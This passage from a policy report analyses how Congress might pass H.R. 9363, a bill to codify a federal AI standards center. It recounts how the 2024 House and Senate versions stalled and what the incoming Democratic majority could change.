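Negotiators can also add text that neither chamber has passed, but they usually want the agreement of the committees responsible for the subject, which for the center are the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, now chairs the Commerce Committee.

The center's chances would also depend on which other provisions accompanied it. President Trump supported overriding state AI laws, but last year's compromise left out a proposal to do so after strong resistance from both parties, MeriTalk reported. H.R. 9363 contains no such override, which should make it easier to add. But the discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan combined the center with an override, and if negotiators made the center part of a deal on state laws, it could fail along with the deal.

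### A spending bill

Congress could also add H.R. 9363 to a spending bill. The rules of both chambers generally forbid using appropriations bills to change permanent law, but each chamber can waive its rules, and large year-end packages have often included unrelated legislation. Congress could then authorize the center in statute and fund it for the year in the same bill.

The timing is poor, however. In mid-November, the Senate Appropriations Committee was still preparing even the Defense Department's spending bill for markup. Congress seems more likely to pass a stopgap than a full set of spending bills before January, and leaders usually try to keep unrelated provisions out of stopgaps.

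### How the 2024 bills failed

The Science Committee approved H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, by voice vote with amendments on 11 September 2024 (Hendrix, 2024, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*). Obernolte and Lieu sponsored the bill, and Lofgren cosponsored it. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, then the committee's chairman, stressed that the day's nine bills didn't "impose regulations and burdensome requirements". Lofgren said that members had worked hard to reach bipartisan agreement on every bill and amendment.

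Developers and safety groups supported H.R. 9497. The House Science Committee listed endorsements from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy, which advocated stronger safeguards on AI, also endorsed it. Many groups had already asked the Senate for the same thing in the July letter, which had 50 signatories.

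The Senate Commerce Committee approved its own version, S. 4178, by voice vote that year, according to MeriTalk. Cantwell, then the committee's chair, was the lead sponsor of S. 4178, which was an earlier form of S. 3952.

The two chambers' texts did not match. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared them that November. The House bill would have established a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, while the Senate bill would have established an AI Safety Institute. The Senate text also left unclear which agency's director would set up the institute. Negotiators could have fixed such differences fairly quickly if they had agreed to pass a bill.

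Supporters hoped to act in the session after the November 2024 election. In late September, Obernolte promised to "fight" for floor time for a related bill on AI incidents (Axios, *House Science advances two AI bills*, 2024). But H.R. 9497 never advanced beyond committee approval. The Senate committee did not formally report S. 4178 until 18 December (U.S. Senate, 2024), 16 days before that Congress ended.

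The defense bill had been the best remaining chance of passage. According to Axios, the Senate bill's supporters could not get it included because a few Senate Republicans, including Cruz, pushed back. Industry support and approval by committees in both chambers were not enough to overcome their opposition.

H.R. 9363 may be easier for those senators to accept. It drops the 2024 House bill's references to safety and its consortium, and puts more emphasis on national security and foreign adversaries. The secretary of commerce would establish the center through the under secretary, whereas the 2024 bill gave the task to the under secretary alone. Republicans would also be codifying an office that a Republican administration has since renamed and redirected. But H.R. 9363 makes more of the center's work mandatory, and it is unclear whether Cruz supports the bill.

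The table lists five bills from the last two Congresses that would codify the center.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Name for the center | Furthest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9497 (2024) | Obernolte (R), Lieu (D) | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | House committee approval |
| S. 4178 (2024) | Cantwell (D), Young (R) | AI Safety Institute | Committee report to the full Senate |
| S. 3952 (2026) | Young (R), Cantwell (D) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Introduction |
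| H.R. 8516 (2026) | Lieu (D) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Introduction |
| H.R. 9363 (2026) | Obernolte (R) | Center for AI Security and Innovation | House committee approval |

The center's bill is one of several that have been reintroduced. At least six of the ten bills the Science Committee approved in June 2026 had forerunners it approved in September 2024, including the CREATE AI Act and the bill on reporting AI flaws. Committee approval has been much easier to get than time on the House or Senate floor.

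### The deadline and the new Congress

If H.R. 9363 lapses on 3 January, a member can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress. It would get a new number, and the committee would normally have to approve it again. After approving H.R. 9497, the committee took 21 months to approve that bill's successor, but agreement on the text could make the next attempt faster.

In practice, the deadline is somewhat earlier. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, and if Congress adjourns during that time, he can kill the bill by not signing it. To prevent this, Congress would have to send him H.R. 9363 by about 22 December. He could still sign it if it reached him later.

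Democrats won the House in November and will take over the majority in January. They will then choose the Science Committee's chair, and Lofgren, its senior Democrat, is the obvious candidate. She has supported both the 2024 bill and H.R. 9363, so the center is unlikely to lose the committee's support. Obernolte would lose much of his influence over the schedule and would probably need a Democrat to lead the bill with him. That could be Foushee, an original cosponsor.

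The new majority may want a stronger bill, though. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, hoped for more attention to consumer protection under the Democrats (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). On 19 November, a bipartisan group of House members announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Its leaders are Whitesides, Beyer and Moran. Whitesides's amendment on autonomous AI research is already in H.R. 9363, Beyer is working on the SAFE AI Act, and Moran cosponsored the "kill switch" bill with Lieu.

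Such members could restore the child safety duties that Foushee withdrew, or make the center part of a law with binding rules for developers. A broader bill would do more if it passed, but it would also contain more for the Senate and President Trump to reject. Lofgren could instead reintroduce the June text early in 2027 and leave the harder questions to a separate bill, much as Obernolte did with the FRONTIER Act.
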